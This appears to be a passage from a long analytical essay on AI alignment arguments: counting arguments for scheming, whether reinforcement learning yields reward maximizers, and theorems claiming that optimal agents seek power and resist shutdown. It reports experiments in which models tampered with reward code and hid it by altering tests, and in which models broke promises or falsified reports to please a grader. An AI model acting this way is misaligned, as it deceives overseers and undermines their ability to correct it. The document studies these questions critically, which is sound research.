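In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, several people defended a corrected argument that weights each possibility by how much training favours it. With the right weighting, the argument no longer predicts overfitting, since many more settings of a network's parameters compute simple functions than complex ones. Commenters disagreed about whether it still predicts scheming. One argued that counting and simplicity are two aspects of the same thing, because a short specification leaves the details of the goal open, and most ways of filling them in give a goal that nobody intended. Another replied that if simplicity sets the probabilities, it's unclear what the counting adds.

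It helps to write out the weighted version. Let *N* be the number of goals of one kind that would produce good behaviour in training, and let *w* be the average probability that training ends on any one of them. Then

odds of a schemer = (*N*ₛ · *w*ₛ) / (*N*ᵢ · *w*ᵢ)

where *s* stands for schemers' goals and *i* for intended ones. Suppose there are a million schemers' goals for every intended goal. If training favours each intended goal by a factor of a thousand, the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of a schemer. If it favours them by a factor of a billion, the odds are 1,000 to 1 against. Nobody knows which factor is closer, and the seven-bit experiment shows that such factors can be astronomically large and still not be enough.

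The count also depends on how finely we divide the goals. If we split every schemer's goal into ten variants, *N*ₛ becomes ten times as large and *w*ₛ a tenth of what it was, so the odds stay the same. *N*ₛ and *w*ₛ affect the odds only through their product, which counting alone doesn't give us. In Hubinger's example, a network that has seen only blue examples of one shape and red examples of another could sort new objects by colour or by shape. Counting the two rules would give even odds, but according to Hubinger the network always sorts by colour.

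One commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* tried to avoid arbitrary categories by considering every possible setting of the weights in a gigantic transformer. The commenter argued that some settings would produce a superintelligence, but only a tiny fraction of those would be friendly. The essay's author replied that hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. Both points seem right. Most possible minds may well be unfriendly, but developers don't draw minds at random, and we can infer little from the fraction about a process that searches in a particular direction.

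The published estimates therefore depend on judgements about training, not on the count. Carlsmith's 25 per cent includes guesses about selection pressure. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, expects developers to train models to follow instructions within ethical limits, and reaches a far lower figure. Belrose and Pope suggest "perhaps 0.1% or less" for scheming that arises spontaneously. The estimates don't all assume the same conditions, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold.

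Belrose and Pope's figure of one in a thousand has the same problem as the argument they criticise. Refuting one reason to expect scheming doesn't make scheming improbable, so to justify a figure that low they need evidence that training disfavours schemers. They suggest some, such as a bias in networks towards functions that change little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. But they only sketch how this general tendency might apply to a very complicated case, and language models already respond sharply to small changes in wording when the meaning changes.

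### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on inductive bias makes the weights look harder to estimate. Hubinger described two ways training might work. In one, the path matters, so similar training runs can end in very different models. In the other, training finds the simplest solution whatever path it takes. Hubinger leaned slightly towards the second, partly because earlier work had found that random sampling and gradient descent tended to find the same functions. If that held generally, we could estimate the weights from the architecture alone. Alexander and colleagues proved that it doesn't hold for wide networks in their setting, where the two methods find completely different functions.

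A model can also perform well on familiar kinds of data after learning the wrong solution, as Vafa and colleagues' orbit predictor and Ye and colleagues' path-finding transformer did. These results support Hubinger's premise that a model's behaviour in training does not determine its underlying solution. But the path-finding transformer learned the exact method once the researchers changed its training data, which counts against treating the outcome as a matter of chance.

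None of these experiments measured motivation. The networks had no long-term goals to protect and didn't know they were in training, so we can't infer from their results how strongly training favours a schemer's goal. Measurements of reward-seeking in language models come closer to testing motivation, but a model that seeks a high score for its own sake is not a schemer in Carlsmith's sense.

Researchers could estimate such weights directly in simple cases. They could train many networks from different starting points on tasks that two known goals explain equally well, then test them in situations where the goals lead to different actions and record how often the networks follow each goal. Repeating this with larger networks and different training data would show whether the proportions are stable enough to extrapolate. Extrapolating to models that understand their own training would be hardest,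 because a schemer would have a reason to act in the test as though it had the intended goal.

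## The claim that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers

Counting arguments do not show which goal training will produce. A more direct argument is that the goal will be reward itself, because reinforcement learning trains a system to maximize reward. On this view, a capable enough system should try to get as much reward as possible, if necessary by taking control of whatever provides it.

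### From a textbook definition to a forecast of disaster

*Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, the field's standard textbook, defines reinforcement learning as learning how to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". That definition could describe what the designers want, what the learning algorithm does, or what the trained agent tries to do. Only a claim about the trained agent supports a forecast of how it will behave outside training.

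The reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing expected total reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out to specify exactly what this requires of a goal. But even if a designer can express a goal as a reward, a system trained on that reward might learn a different goal.

In one theoretical model the agent does maximize reward, because its definition requires it to. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent that, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes, sends an action to its environment at each step and gets back an observation and a reward. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced what it has seen so far, and gives a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so that simpler explanations count for more. It then chooses the action

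*a*ₜ = arg maxₐ *E*[*r*ₜ + *r*ₜ₊₁ + … + *r*ₘ | history, *a*]

where *E* is the average over all those programs, *m* is the last step it plans for, and it will choose later actions in the same way. Reward appears inside the rule for choosing actions. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but it became a common picture of what a very capable reinforcement learner would be like.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) drew an alarming conclusion from a similar idealised agent in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Suppose a person watches a robot clean a room and types in a score. The robot could conclude that the score depends on the room, or that it depends on whatever number reaches the computer. While the person types honest scores, both hypotheses predict them equally well, so by Bayes' rule the evidence leaves their relative odds unchanged:

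*P*(number | scores) / *P*(room | scores) = *P*(number) / *P*(room)

The robot could test which hypothesis is right by typing a number itself. The result would favour the hypothesis about the number, because the computer passes on whatever anyone types. Cohen and colleagues conclude that such an agent has an incentive to interfere with its own reward, a behaviour researchers call wireheading. In a summary for The Decoder, they wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

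The point about evidence is convincing for an idealised agent that already plans to get whatever its reward indicates. But applying it to a real network requires assuming that training will produce such an agent.

MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of "lethalities", also warns that an AI could get a high reward by deceiving or replacing the people who provide it, and that a powerful AI would want control of its "reward button". Another item on the list denies that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers, although people often cite the list for that claim. Evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, yet humans don't explicitly pursue it, and Yudkowsky expects training on a loss function to go wrong in the same way. The warning about the reward button is mostly a conditional claim that the result would be deadly if training did make reward an AI's goal.

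### What reward does in the policy gradient

To see what the training procedure implies, it helps to write it out. Let τ be a complete run, made up of situations *s*ₜ and actions *a*ₜ, and let *R*(τ) be its reward. If π_θ(*a* | *s*) is the probability that a network with weights θ chooses action *a* in situation *s*, training tries to raise the average reward

*J*(θ) = *E*[*R*(τ)]

The probability of a run is the product of the network's probabilities for its actions and the world's probabilities for what follows them. The world's part doesn't depend on θ. Since the slope of any probability *P* equals *P* times the slope of log *P*, the world's part drops out and leaves the policy gradient:

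∇*J*(θ) = *E*[*R*(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)]

Each term in the sum gives the direction to move the weights to make an action more probable, and the reward only sets how far to move them.

Suppose that a single weight θ determines the probability *p* of an action, with *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−θ)). The slope of log *p* with respect to θ is then 1 − *p*. Suppose also that *p* is 20 per cent, and that the network takes the action and earns a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, θ rises by 0.5 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, which raises *p* to 27 per cent. A reward of 2 would have raised it to 36 per cent, and a reward of 0 would have left it unchanged. In practice, algorithms usually subtract an average from the reward first, so that below-average results make an action less likely.

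The network never has to receive the reward. When developers train a language model, software typically calculates the reward after the model has finished writing. The training equation doesn't require the network to represent reward, let alone value it. But the equation adjusts the network to increase expected reward, so training favours any process inside the network that leads to more reward, which could include thinking about reward.

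### Turner's case against reward maximizers

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner made the influential argument that reinforcement learning will probably not produce agents whose main aim is reward. He argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and these need not be about reward. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without getting reward.

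In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens habits such as recognising trash and picking it up. Later the robot learns that the button causes these changes. Turner asks why it would then want to press the button, since training has never strengthened thoughts about doing so. A robot that cared about clearing up trash might avoid the button, because pressing it could change what the robot cared about and leave more trash lying around.

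Turner argues that selecting for something doesn't necessarily produce agents that pursue it, using the same evolution analogy as Yudkowsky. He is answering the objection that training selects networks for high reward, so it should select those that pursue reward. If a robot gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training selects equally for getting reward, reaching the goal and approaching red things.

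The analogy with evolution is a good answer to the claim that selection *must* produce reward maximizers. It is weak evidence about what neural networks tend to learn, because evolution acts on genes over many generations, while gradient descent adjusts a network's weights directly.

Turner also discusses theorems that guarantee an optimal policy. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table of how good each situation is and repeatedly passes the value of a good situation back to the situations that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world gave an enormous reward, that value would eventually reach the agent's current location, and the agent would go and get it. Such theorems assume that the algorithm considers every possibility. A real agent can't try everything, since some actions would destroy it. If it never tries the reward button, that action is never reinforced.

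Paul Christiano objected in the comments that this argument relies on reward matching the task almost perfectly in practice. If a system understands the world well, he wrote, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should come to favour it. Lukas Finnveden made a similar point there about human feedback. If an AI can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer people will rate highest, training can favour that way of thinking even if the AI never finds a reward button.

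Turner criticizes an argument from structure, but he argues from structure himself, inferring what a trained network will care about from how the policy gradient updates it. To make this inference, he assumes that the thoughts behind early successes will mostly concern the task, so training will have few thoughts about reward to strengthen. A 2023 note at the top of the essay limits it to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without giving it a model of the world to plan with. Turner accepts that AIXI maximizes reward, but doubts that real systems trained by reinforcement learning become more like AIXI as they improve.

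### Planning that a model-free algorithm can teach

In the discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern argues that Turner's conclusion fails even if it is limited to model-free methods, because a model-free algorithm can train a network that learns to plan.

Gwern's example is a choice between two levers, one of which gives a reward. A simple network with no input learns to pull the left lever. If the researcher then stops training and swaps the levers, the network keeps pulling left. Suppose the researcher instead uses the same model-free algorithm to train a recurrent network that receives its past rewards as input, and swaps the levers from time to time during training. After a swap, this network pulls the wrong lever a few times, perhaps five, and then switches without any change to its weights.

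Waiting for several failures before switching levers makes sense. Suppose that the good lever pays out 80 per cent of the time and the bad one 20 per cent, and that the odds of a recent swap are 1 to 1,000. A failure is four times as likely if the levers have been swapped. Four failures multiply the odds of a swap by only 256, but five multiply them by 1,024, which makes a swap the more likely explanation. A network that switches after five failures behaves as though it had done this calculation.

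The example refutes the claim that a model-free algorithm can't produce a network that adapts its actions to get more reward. It doesn't establish what the network values, because the game has no task apart from getting reward. Nor does it prove that the network plans, since, as Gwern points out, a one-line program that counts recent rewards could replace the network. But it does show that the result of training depends on the network's inputs, its size and the variety of its training, as well as on the algorithm.

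### When the task and the grader agree

Training can't distinguish a model that tries to complete the task from one that tries to satisfy the grader if both take the same actions. Average reward, like the pretraining loss, depends on the weights only through the network's output probabilities, so two networks that behave identically in training get the same average reward.

Doing a task correctly and doing what the grader rewards differ when the grader makes mistakes. Suppose 1 per cent of programming tasks have faulty tests that only a wrong program passes. A model that always writes correct programs passes 99 per cent of the time, while one that always does what the grader rewards passes every time. The difference is small, but it favours the second model throughout training, which is Christiano's point. However, a model could do just as well by habitually copying the expected answers whenever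 a test looks odd. A high score on faulty tests therefore shows that the model learned to exploit them, but not why.

People call many different behaviours "reward hacking", and the evidence needed for each is different.

| Behaviour | Example | Does it show that the model values reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Writing the expected test answers into a program | No, a learned habit is enough |
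| Reward-seeking | Choosing a coding style because the grader is thought to prefer it | No, approval may be a means to something else |
| Reward tampering | Editing the code that calculates the reward | Not by itself, for the same reason |
| Reward maximizing | Reliably choosing reward over completing the task, for its own sake | Yes |

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, stress in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that reward hacking and reward-seeking can each occur without the other. A model can learn to mark difficult tests as "skip" without reasoning about its score, and a model that constantly reasons about its grader can still behave well if it expects the grader to reward good behaviour.

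Reward is also only one of several things a model could pursue with the same results in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses that term for AIs that pursue reward or something closely tied to whether training keeps their behaviour. Some would want the highest reward for a whole run. Others would care only about the return, the discounted sum of rewards that reinforces the current action:

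*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

where γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Developers of language models usually give a single reward at the end. Without discounting, the return is then the same for every action, so a model that wants a high return acts just like one that wants a high reward for the run. The difference might matter later, because a model that cared about only one action at a time would find it hard to carry out a takeover, which needs many.

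An influence-seeker, by contrast, would give up reward if that made developers more likely to deploy it. Redwood Research suggests that developers could often catch an ordinary reward-seeker by honestly offering it control of its own training in an isolated environment and seeing whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An influence-seeker would have a reason to decline, so training models until they pass this test might replace a motive developers can notice with one they can't. These types are idealised, and Redwood Research considers it far from certain that any will arise. Even so, ruling out a literal reward maximizer would not rule out every AI that behaves well only because of how people select it.

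### Evidence from a coin and a reward file

An agent that learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin in the video game CoinRun is a clear counterexample to the claim that training on reward must produce a reward maximizer. Lauro Langosco and colleagues described it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still jumped over obstacles competently, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level, passing up an easy reward. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal its designers didn't intend.

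The CoinRun result supports Turner and Yudkowsky's shared view that a network may pursue something that was only correlated with reward during training. It is much weaker evidence about language models, because the CoinRun agent had no concept of reward that training could have strengthened.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a language model would change its own reward if it could. They trained a version of Claude on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, from agreeing with a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then put the model in a new environment where it could edit the code that calculated its reward. It edited that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also altered the tests that might have exposed the change. A model trained only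 to be helpful never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials.

Turner, who gives a lower count of 8 in about 33,000, sees this as support for his prediction. The low rate is hard to reconcile with a model that mainly sought reward, unless it expected to be caught or seldom noticed the opportunity. But the comparison with the helpful model suggests that rewarding minor cheating made more serious cheating slightly more likely, although nobody had trained the model to cheat in that way.

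### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Newer models often reason about graders without any prompting. In one test, researchers asked a late-training version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. Such reasoning is hard to interpret. As Turner notes, a model may use "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeat what it has read about AI, want reward for some further purpose, or value it for its own sake. A model may also act on beliefs about its grader that it never writes down.

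The full paper by the OpenAI and Apollo team, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), avoids relying on what the model writes. The researchers changed what a model believed about its grader and measured whether its behaviour changed too. They did this in four steps:

1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader rewards one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. In some, for example, the grader favours single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership favours double ones.
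2. They trained one copy of the model to predict the text of these documents.
3. They trained a second copy on documents in which the two preferences were swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behaviour.

For a feature *f*, such as single quotation marks, the measure is

grader gap = rate of *f* (grader wants *f*, other wants the opposite) − rate of *f* (other wants *f*, grader wants the opposite)

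A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The documents described what each authority wanted but never showed an AI acting on it, so the model couldn't copy the behaviour from them. The researchers left the preferences out of the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise that it was being tested.

The experiment needed the opposing authority because models can infer one party's preferences from another's. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership must want it too. Similarly, a model that adopted the grader's style might be trying to please users, having inferred that they share the grader's preference. This explanation fails if the model has also learned that users want the opposite.

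Højmark and colleagues checked the method by training three models, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure usually identified the right authority, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests. The grader gap for one coding feature, averaged over the three opposing authorities, rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

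The main experiment used checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from o3's reinforcement learning. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader gap grew during training, while the model's preferences among the other authorities changed much less. The gap clearly grew on two of the four main sets, and the results were mixed on the other two.

The researchers then tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain file-editing tool, even though it needed the tool to finish the work. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each broke its promise.

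| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second task, in which the model had to falsify a report to succeed, also produced a small difference early in training and a large one later.

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at about the same rate before it was trained on the documents about completion, so those documents did not make it dishonest. The belief that the grader rewards honesty cut the rate to 9 per cent. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level. The researchers suspect that all the documents made honesty more salient to the model, whichever authority they said favoured it. The difference between the two copies is therefore better evidence than either rate alone.

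The copy with the 9 per cent figure had learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished, yet it usually kept its promise and left the task undone. Its behaviour followed the grader in both conditions, rather than a simple determination to finish tasks or its developers' wishes as it understood them.

### How far the o3 result reaches

The checkpoints had received no safety training, so the figures don't apply to the o3 that people used. In a related experiment with hints about rewards, the released model followed the hints less often than the late checkpoint did. Safety training may have reduced the tendency, or it may have taught the model to recognise when acting on it would look bad.

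The trend also comes from a single training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. The researchers had to refine their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so finding no gap in another model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents failed to change its beliefs. More capable models might also notice that someone had implanted a belief. There is similar evidence from elsewhere, though. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has an internal representation of its grader, and that suppressing this representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

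The method can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means, for example to avoid having its goals changed. Cohen has argued that the motive matters little for predicting behaviour, since an agent that works out what produces reward and pursues it will act the same way whatever its reason. This is plausible while the grader has power over the model. Once the grader loses that power, a model that valued approval itself might still seek it, but one that wanted it only as a means has no reason to keep behaving well.

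### Which claims Turner keeps

Turner still defends the 2022 essay's three main claims: reward is not by definition what a trained agent pursues, reward functions in realistic settings don't represent goals, and systems trained by reinforcement learning won't primarily pursue the reward signal. He argues that most reward hacking by language models is specification gaming, which the essay was not about.

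But Turner has withdrawn one argument. He had reasoned that reward could become a system's main goal only if training strengthened thoughts about reward early on, when the system wouldn't yet know about reward. This may be true of a robot that learns from scratch, but a language model has read about reward, graders and reinforcement learning before its reinforcement learning starts, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the beginning. The policy gradient is the same in both cases, and Turner's linking assumption failed because he had pictured a different starting network. The original essay acknowledged that he hadn't analysed pretrained language models.

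He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. Besides what models know from pretraining, he thinks they may learn from their reading that smart AIs pursue reward and then act accordingly, and that developers could easily make a model prioritise reward if they tried. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer spontaneously, and has said what would prove him wrong. A published result would have to show a system that

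- chooses reward without task completion over task completion without reward more than 70 per cent of the time, in varied situations;
- learned to do so through standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions or examples of maximizing reward; and
- tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with it or deceiving the process that assigns it.

The o3 experiment doesn't meet this test. The late checkpoint left a task undone when it believed that the grader was grading for honesty, which resembles the first condition, but it didn't try to alter its reward. Denison and colleagues' model did tamper with its reward, but far too rarely to meet the test, and only after training that rewarded other kinds of cheating.

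The test is clear, but it is too strict to catch the behaviour that developers now need to worry about. A model that keeps or breaks a promise according to what it thinks the grader wants is unreliable even if it never tampers with the reward code. Christiano anticipated this better than Turner did. He expected a system that understood the world well to learn to choose actions because they would be rewarded, and the growth in o3's grader gap is what that mechanism would produce. Turner was right that nobody can derive this outcome from the definition of reinforcement learning, and the CoinRun agent shows that it doesn't always happen. Cohen and colleagues may be right about an agent that plans to maximize reward, but no experiment has yet shown that ordinary training produces one.

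Even an AI that didn't care about reward might take control of the button. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the 2022 essay, said that such an AI would probably want to stop anyone from using the button to change its values. Pope called this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking, and the argument for it doesn't depend on which goal the AI acquired in training.

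## The claim that optimal agents seek power

The idea that an AI would seek power whatever its goal is older than today's language models. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) predicted that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect their goals from modification, defend themselves and acquire resources. Omohundro was answering people who assumed that a system with a harmless goal would be harmless. Marvin Minsky had given an extreme example, in which an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the whole planet into computers to help find a proof.

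Philosophers call the idea that optimal agents seek power "instrumental convergence", because the same means serve many different ends. Researchers have tried to derive it mathematically in two ways. Some count the goals for which keeping power is the best plan. Others argue first that any capable agent must be maximizing some quantity, and then that such an agent will seek power.

### One room on the left, two on the right

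Suppose an agent stands in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to one room, and the right door leads to a corridor with two more rooms. The agent will stay forever in whichever room it enters. Each room has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. Each room is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best room is on the right two times in three. Alex Turner uses the same example in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, with candy on one side and a choice between chocolate and a hug on the other.

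The result depends on how much the agent cares about the future. Let *c* be the reward in the left room, *w* a random reward for standing in the corridor, and *M* the higher of the two rewards on the right. With a discount factor γ, going right is better when

(1 − γ)*w* + γ*M* > *c*

Since *c* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability that it falls below the left-hand side is just the average of the left-hand side. The average of *w* is 1/2 and the average of *M* is 2/3, so

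*P*(right is better) = (1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3 = 1/2 + γ/6

An agent that cares only about its next step has, on average, no preference for going right. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the probability that the agent prefers going right rises to two in three.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measures it by the average reward an optimal agent could expect across many reward functions. The best of *n* random rewards averages *n*/(*n* + 1). For a very patient agent, power is therefore 1/2 in the left room, 2/3 in the corridor and 3/4 in the hall, where all three rooms are still available.

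Their theorem doesn't require the rewards to be random. Take any three different rewards, such as 10, 5 and 0, and assign them to the rooms in all six possible ways. The 10 is on the left in two cases and on the right in four. Whatever the numbers are, at least as many assignments favour the side with more options. The theorem extends this reasoning to much larger environments under these conditions:

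- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- The policy is optimal for its reward function.
- The options on one side include a copy of the options on the other, so that relabelling the states turns every plan for the smaller side into a plan for the larger.
- "Most reward functions" means most ways of reassigning the same rewards to different states, with every reassignment counted equally.

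The main result about shutdown also assumes that the agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future. If the agent can never leave shutdown once it enters, and could instead reach a thousand other end states, shutdown is best for only about one reward function in a thousand. Turner and colleagues concluded that such agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible".

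Even in these simple worlds, the optimal action doesn't always give the agent more power. Turner describes an environment and a distribution of rewards for which the optimal agent has about a 91 per cent chance of going to a state with no further choices rather than one where it still has a choice. The theorem needs its symmetry condition to exclude cases like this.

### From optimal policies to trained networks

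To apply the theorem to a real AI, we have to assume that training produces something like an optimal policy for a reward function chosen without bias from all possible ones. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, though they expected their main conclusions to generalise. They also acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

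As with counting arguments about scheming, we can learn little from the number of goals that favour power unless we know how likely training is to produce each of them. The count also depends on how we describe the world. If the room on the left has a lamp that the agent can leave on or off, and we treat these as two end states with separate rewards, each side has two options and the preference for the right disappears. For a system whose reward depends only on the text of a single answer, the end states are the possible answers. Seizing a power station would not make more answers available, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the system to seize one.

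Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, removed the assumption that the agent is optimal. They considered any decision procedure with an adjustable setting, such as a utility function, that determines what it aims for. They call the procedure retargetable if every setting that leads to outcome A has *n* different rearrangements that lead to an outcome in a larger set B, with no overlap between the rearrangements of different settings. If a procedure is retargetable, at least *n* times as many settings lead to an outcome in B as lead to A.

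"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" mainly illustrates its theorem with the video game Pac-Man, where going left means death by ghost and going right leads to a cherry or an apple. A procedure that maximizes utility avoids the ghost for most utility functions. A procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 and goes left only if the number is 1 also avoids the ghost for most of its inputs. The theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that always goes left, because that procedure is not retargetable.

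The theorem also covers a procedure that picks one of the three outcomes at random. This procedure survives two times in three, as often as the patient agent in the hall goes right, but it has no goal. If someone locked the right-hand door, an agent that valued something behind it would look for a key, while the random procedure would not. People worry about power-seeking AI because of that persistence, and a tendency to end up in the larger set of outcomes doesn't show that an agent has it.

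Turner and Tadepalli argue that more powerful reinforcement learning will be more retargetable, because developers will be able to train agents to do more things by changing the reward. They speculate that such training may eventually produce agents that take power from people. But if developers can train agents to produce many outcomes, they can also train them to produce harmless ones. The count would be more informative if training often gave agents a goal the developers didn't intend, selected more or less at random. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens or which goals result.

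Having many options is also different from taking options away from people. Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet formally understand when policies that seek power in their sense would disempower other agents. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines whether this family of theorems supports the claim that AI may soon threaten human existence. To get from the theorems to that claim, we would need evidence about what real systems can do and what people would do to stop them.

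### Turner's change of mind

Turner at first drew strong conclusions from the work. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he cited the theorem as a reason to avoid building AI that picks whichever outcome scores best on some objective, since he thought very few objectives would be safe to maximize.

In May 2023 Turner added a warning to his explanation of the theorem, calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He said it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning, and expected it to harm the intuitions of readers who had not absorbed his later argument that reward isn't what a trained agent pursues. He thought his paper with Tadepalli treated reward more realistically, though in a footnote they caution that they are speaking loosely when they use reward functions to describe a trained agent's goals.

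This correction leaves the mathematics intact. If an agent did have a goal concerning the state of the world and planned well to achieve it, we could still use the theorem to learn something about which plans serve most such goals. Turner withdrew the inference from the reward function developers write to the goal the network learns. The agent that was trained to collect a coin but ran past it shows why this inference is unreliable.

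### How large is the bias?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that instrumental convergence makes catastrophe the default outcome of building superintelligent machines. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to test the convergence thesis, asking what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were random. Gallow found that such an agent would still be biased towards some choices, including those that leave less to chance and those that preserve its current desires.

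A bias of this kind can be small. Suppose an agent can have outcome A for certain, outcome B for certain, or a coin flip between C and D, and that all four utilities are random numbers between 0 and 1. The value of the coin flip is the average of two random numbers, which is less often extreme than a single one, so the coin flip is the best choice 29 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for each of the certain outcomes. This bias towards certainty would barely help us predict what the agent will do if we knew nothing else about it.

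The bias against shutdown can be much larger, as the example with a thousand end states shows. Its size depends almost entirely on how many end states we count and on giving them equal weight. A developer who trains a system to accept shutdown is trying to change that weighting.

Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. This needn't contradict Gallow, since an agent might usually choose to keep its goals without being irrational if it let them change. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Stealing a computer might make an agent very slightly more likely to prove a theorem, but it doesn't follow that an agent with that goal has good reason to steal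 one.

### Money pumps and expected utility

The second argument that optimal agents seek power starts with a person who prefers Rome to Paris, Paris to Oslo, and Oslo to Rome. If they hold a ticket to Rome, they will pay a euro to swap it for Oslo, another to swap Oslo for Paris, and a third to swap Paris for Rome. They end up with the ticket they started with and three euros less. This is a money pump, and the usual conclusion is that a capable agent would not have preferences that let others exploit it this way.

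Advocates combine this thought with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about choices between lotteries, which are options with known probabilities. The theorem places four conditions on an agent's preferences:

1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
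3. Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still does when each is mixed in the same proportion with any third lottery.
4. Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

An agent meets all four axioms exactly when we can assign a number *u*(*x*) to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, Σ *p*(*x*) · *u*(*x*). The rest of the argument has two steps, and each needs its own defence. The first is that advanced AIs will avoid exploitable preferences and so will maximize expected utility. The second is that, because they maximize expected utility, they will pursue goals, gather resources and resist shutdown.

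Rohin Shah, who co-authored the paper on the power-seeking theorem, disputed the last step in 2018, pointing out that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For any agent, let *U*(*h*, *a*) be 1 if *a* is the action it would take after history *h*, and 0 otherwise. The agent then gets the highest possible score at every step, even if it is a robot that only twitches. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise notes that coherence is consistent with any behaviour. We therefore can't predict that an AI will seek power from the fact that it maximizes expected utility, unless we also know something about what its utility function values. For example, gathering resources might score well under a function that depends only on the state of the world at the end, but not under one that scores each twitch.

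*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound, but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the weaker claim that the arguments identify a pressure towards pursuing goals, not a logical guarantee. One difficulty for this view is that the traveller with the three tickets considers every swap an improvement, so they may notice the missing three euros and still not know which preference to change.

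A better reply is that if developers reward an AI for results, going round in circles will get less reward than making progress, so training will tend to remove it. This is a good reason to expect capable systems to be organised around outcomes to some extent, but it is a claim about what training rewards and does not depend on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

### An agent with gaps in its preferences

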